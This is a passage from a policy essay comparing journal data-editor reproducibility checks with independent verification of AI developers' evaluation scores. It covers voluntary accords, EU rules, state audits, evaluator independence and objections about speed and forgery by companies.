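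Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, has some useful rules for such a report. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that employees told the assessors, Apollo can say so. A report on published scores would need few redactions since, for example, stating that a weapons-test score failed to match reveals nothing about how to build a weapon.

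### Who could refuse?

A data editor's report has force because the journal controls publication, which the author wants. A developer wants to release its model and advertise its scores, so an outsider checking its evaluations would need some control over either to have similar force.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 includes outsiders but gives them little power. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page, voluntary document signed by six companies. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They will aim to have a board committee review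 their compliance by January 31, 2027.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real, because a company could meet its commitment by hiring an auditor who never looks at an evaluation transcript.

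The board committee is the closest equivalent to a journal editor, since it receives the auditor's reports and could press for a delay. But it is part of the company that wants to release the model.

The federal government may also see a model early. Newsday reports that a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for vetting the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A month would probably be enough for all three layers in the example. But in September, advocacy groups complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework was not public. If agencies keep their findings confidential too, readers won't learn whether anyone checked a particular score.

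European rules come closer to what a data editor enforces. The International Network notes that an appendix to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility. Companies that sign the Code must also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, though Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code does not specify what this means in practice. Signing is voluntary, but the EU AI Act is law, and its Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A minor error, such as a mistyped benchmark score, would hardly justify a recall. The Commission could more plausibly treat an evaluation package as the normal way to demonstrate reproducibility, so a developer without one would have to demonstrate reproducibility by other means.

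Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An auditor could ask for the package and report any mismatches, but this would be equivalent to a journal's refusal to publish only if a failed audit could delay a release.

Private organisations have some influence too. A benchmark's owner can leave a score off its leaderboard until the developer supplies the transcripts. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, which would give developers a commercial reason to pass them.

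A developer could also agree by contract to label a safety score "independently checked" only after its auditor has re-scored it, and to label every other score "unchecked". The auditor could then refuse to approve a score without having to stop the model's release. This power is weaker than the AEA's because readers may ignore the label, but the signatories could include it in the auditor contracts they are due to sign this month.

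### Objections to the analogy

Critics could argue that a data editor's methods suit honest authors but would fail against a company with billions of dollars at stake. An economist whose code fails loses a few weeks, whereas a developer that delays a release may lose customers to a rival, and a higher score on a dangerous-capability test may require expensive safeguards. A company determined to deceive could edit its transcripts or leave out its worst runs.

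The objection is correct that re-scoring can't detect forged transcripts. But forging thousands of them requires more people to keep a secret than rounding up a score does, and it leaves false files that an investigator or former employee might later expose. A random fresh run would also reveal a forged score that was far enough from the true one. Ordinary mistakes and convenient omissions are probably much more common than forgery, and the first two layers address those directly.

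Another difficulty is that there are few developers. The *American Economic Review* can reject any author without harming itself, whereas an evaluator that angers one leading AI company may lose a large part of its income. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developers, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These rules would help, but a company could still hire a friendlier evaluator the next year. A common fund that assigned checkers to reports would take that choice away from the company, much as a shared verification team could serve several journals.

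The small number of developers also makes the work manageable. If six companies each published ten evaluation reports a year, a shared team would have 60 reports to check, while the AEA's Lab handles about 400 articles. If each report contained 40 scores, a program could re-score most of the 2,400 results.

Speed is harder to deal with. The median AEA paper took four to six weeks to reach full acceptance, while Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. Findings can quickly go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse when their key assumptions no longer hold.

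Outsiders can read only a little in a short time. According to Mother Jones, the outside researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face spent six days on site in total and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people. Re-scoring with a fixed program needs much less judgement and can begin as soon as the first transcripts exist. Economists often write new code for each paper, but a developer's next report will reuse much of the same harness and many of the same graders, so later checks should go faster than the first.

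The checker may still not have time for fresh runs in the days before a launch. For a coding benchmark, the developer could release the model with the score marked "unchecked" and correct it later if necessary. That isn't acceptable for a score used to decide whether the release is safe, so the checker should run those tests first.
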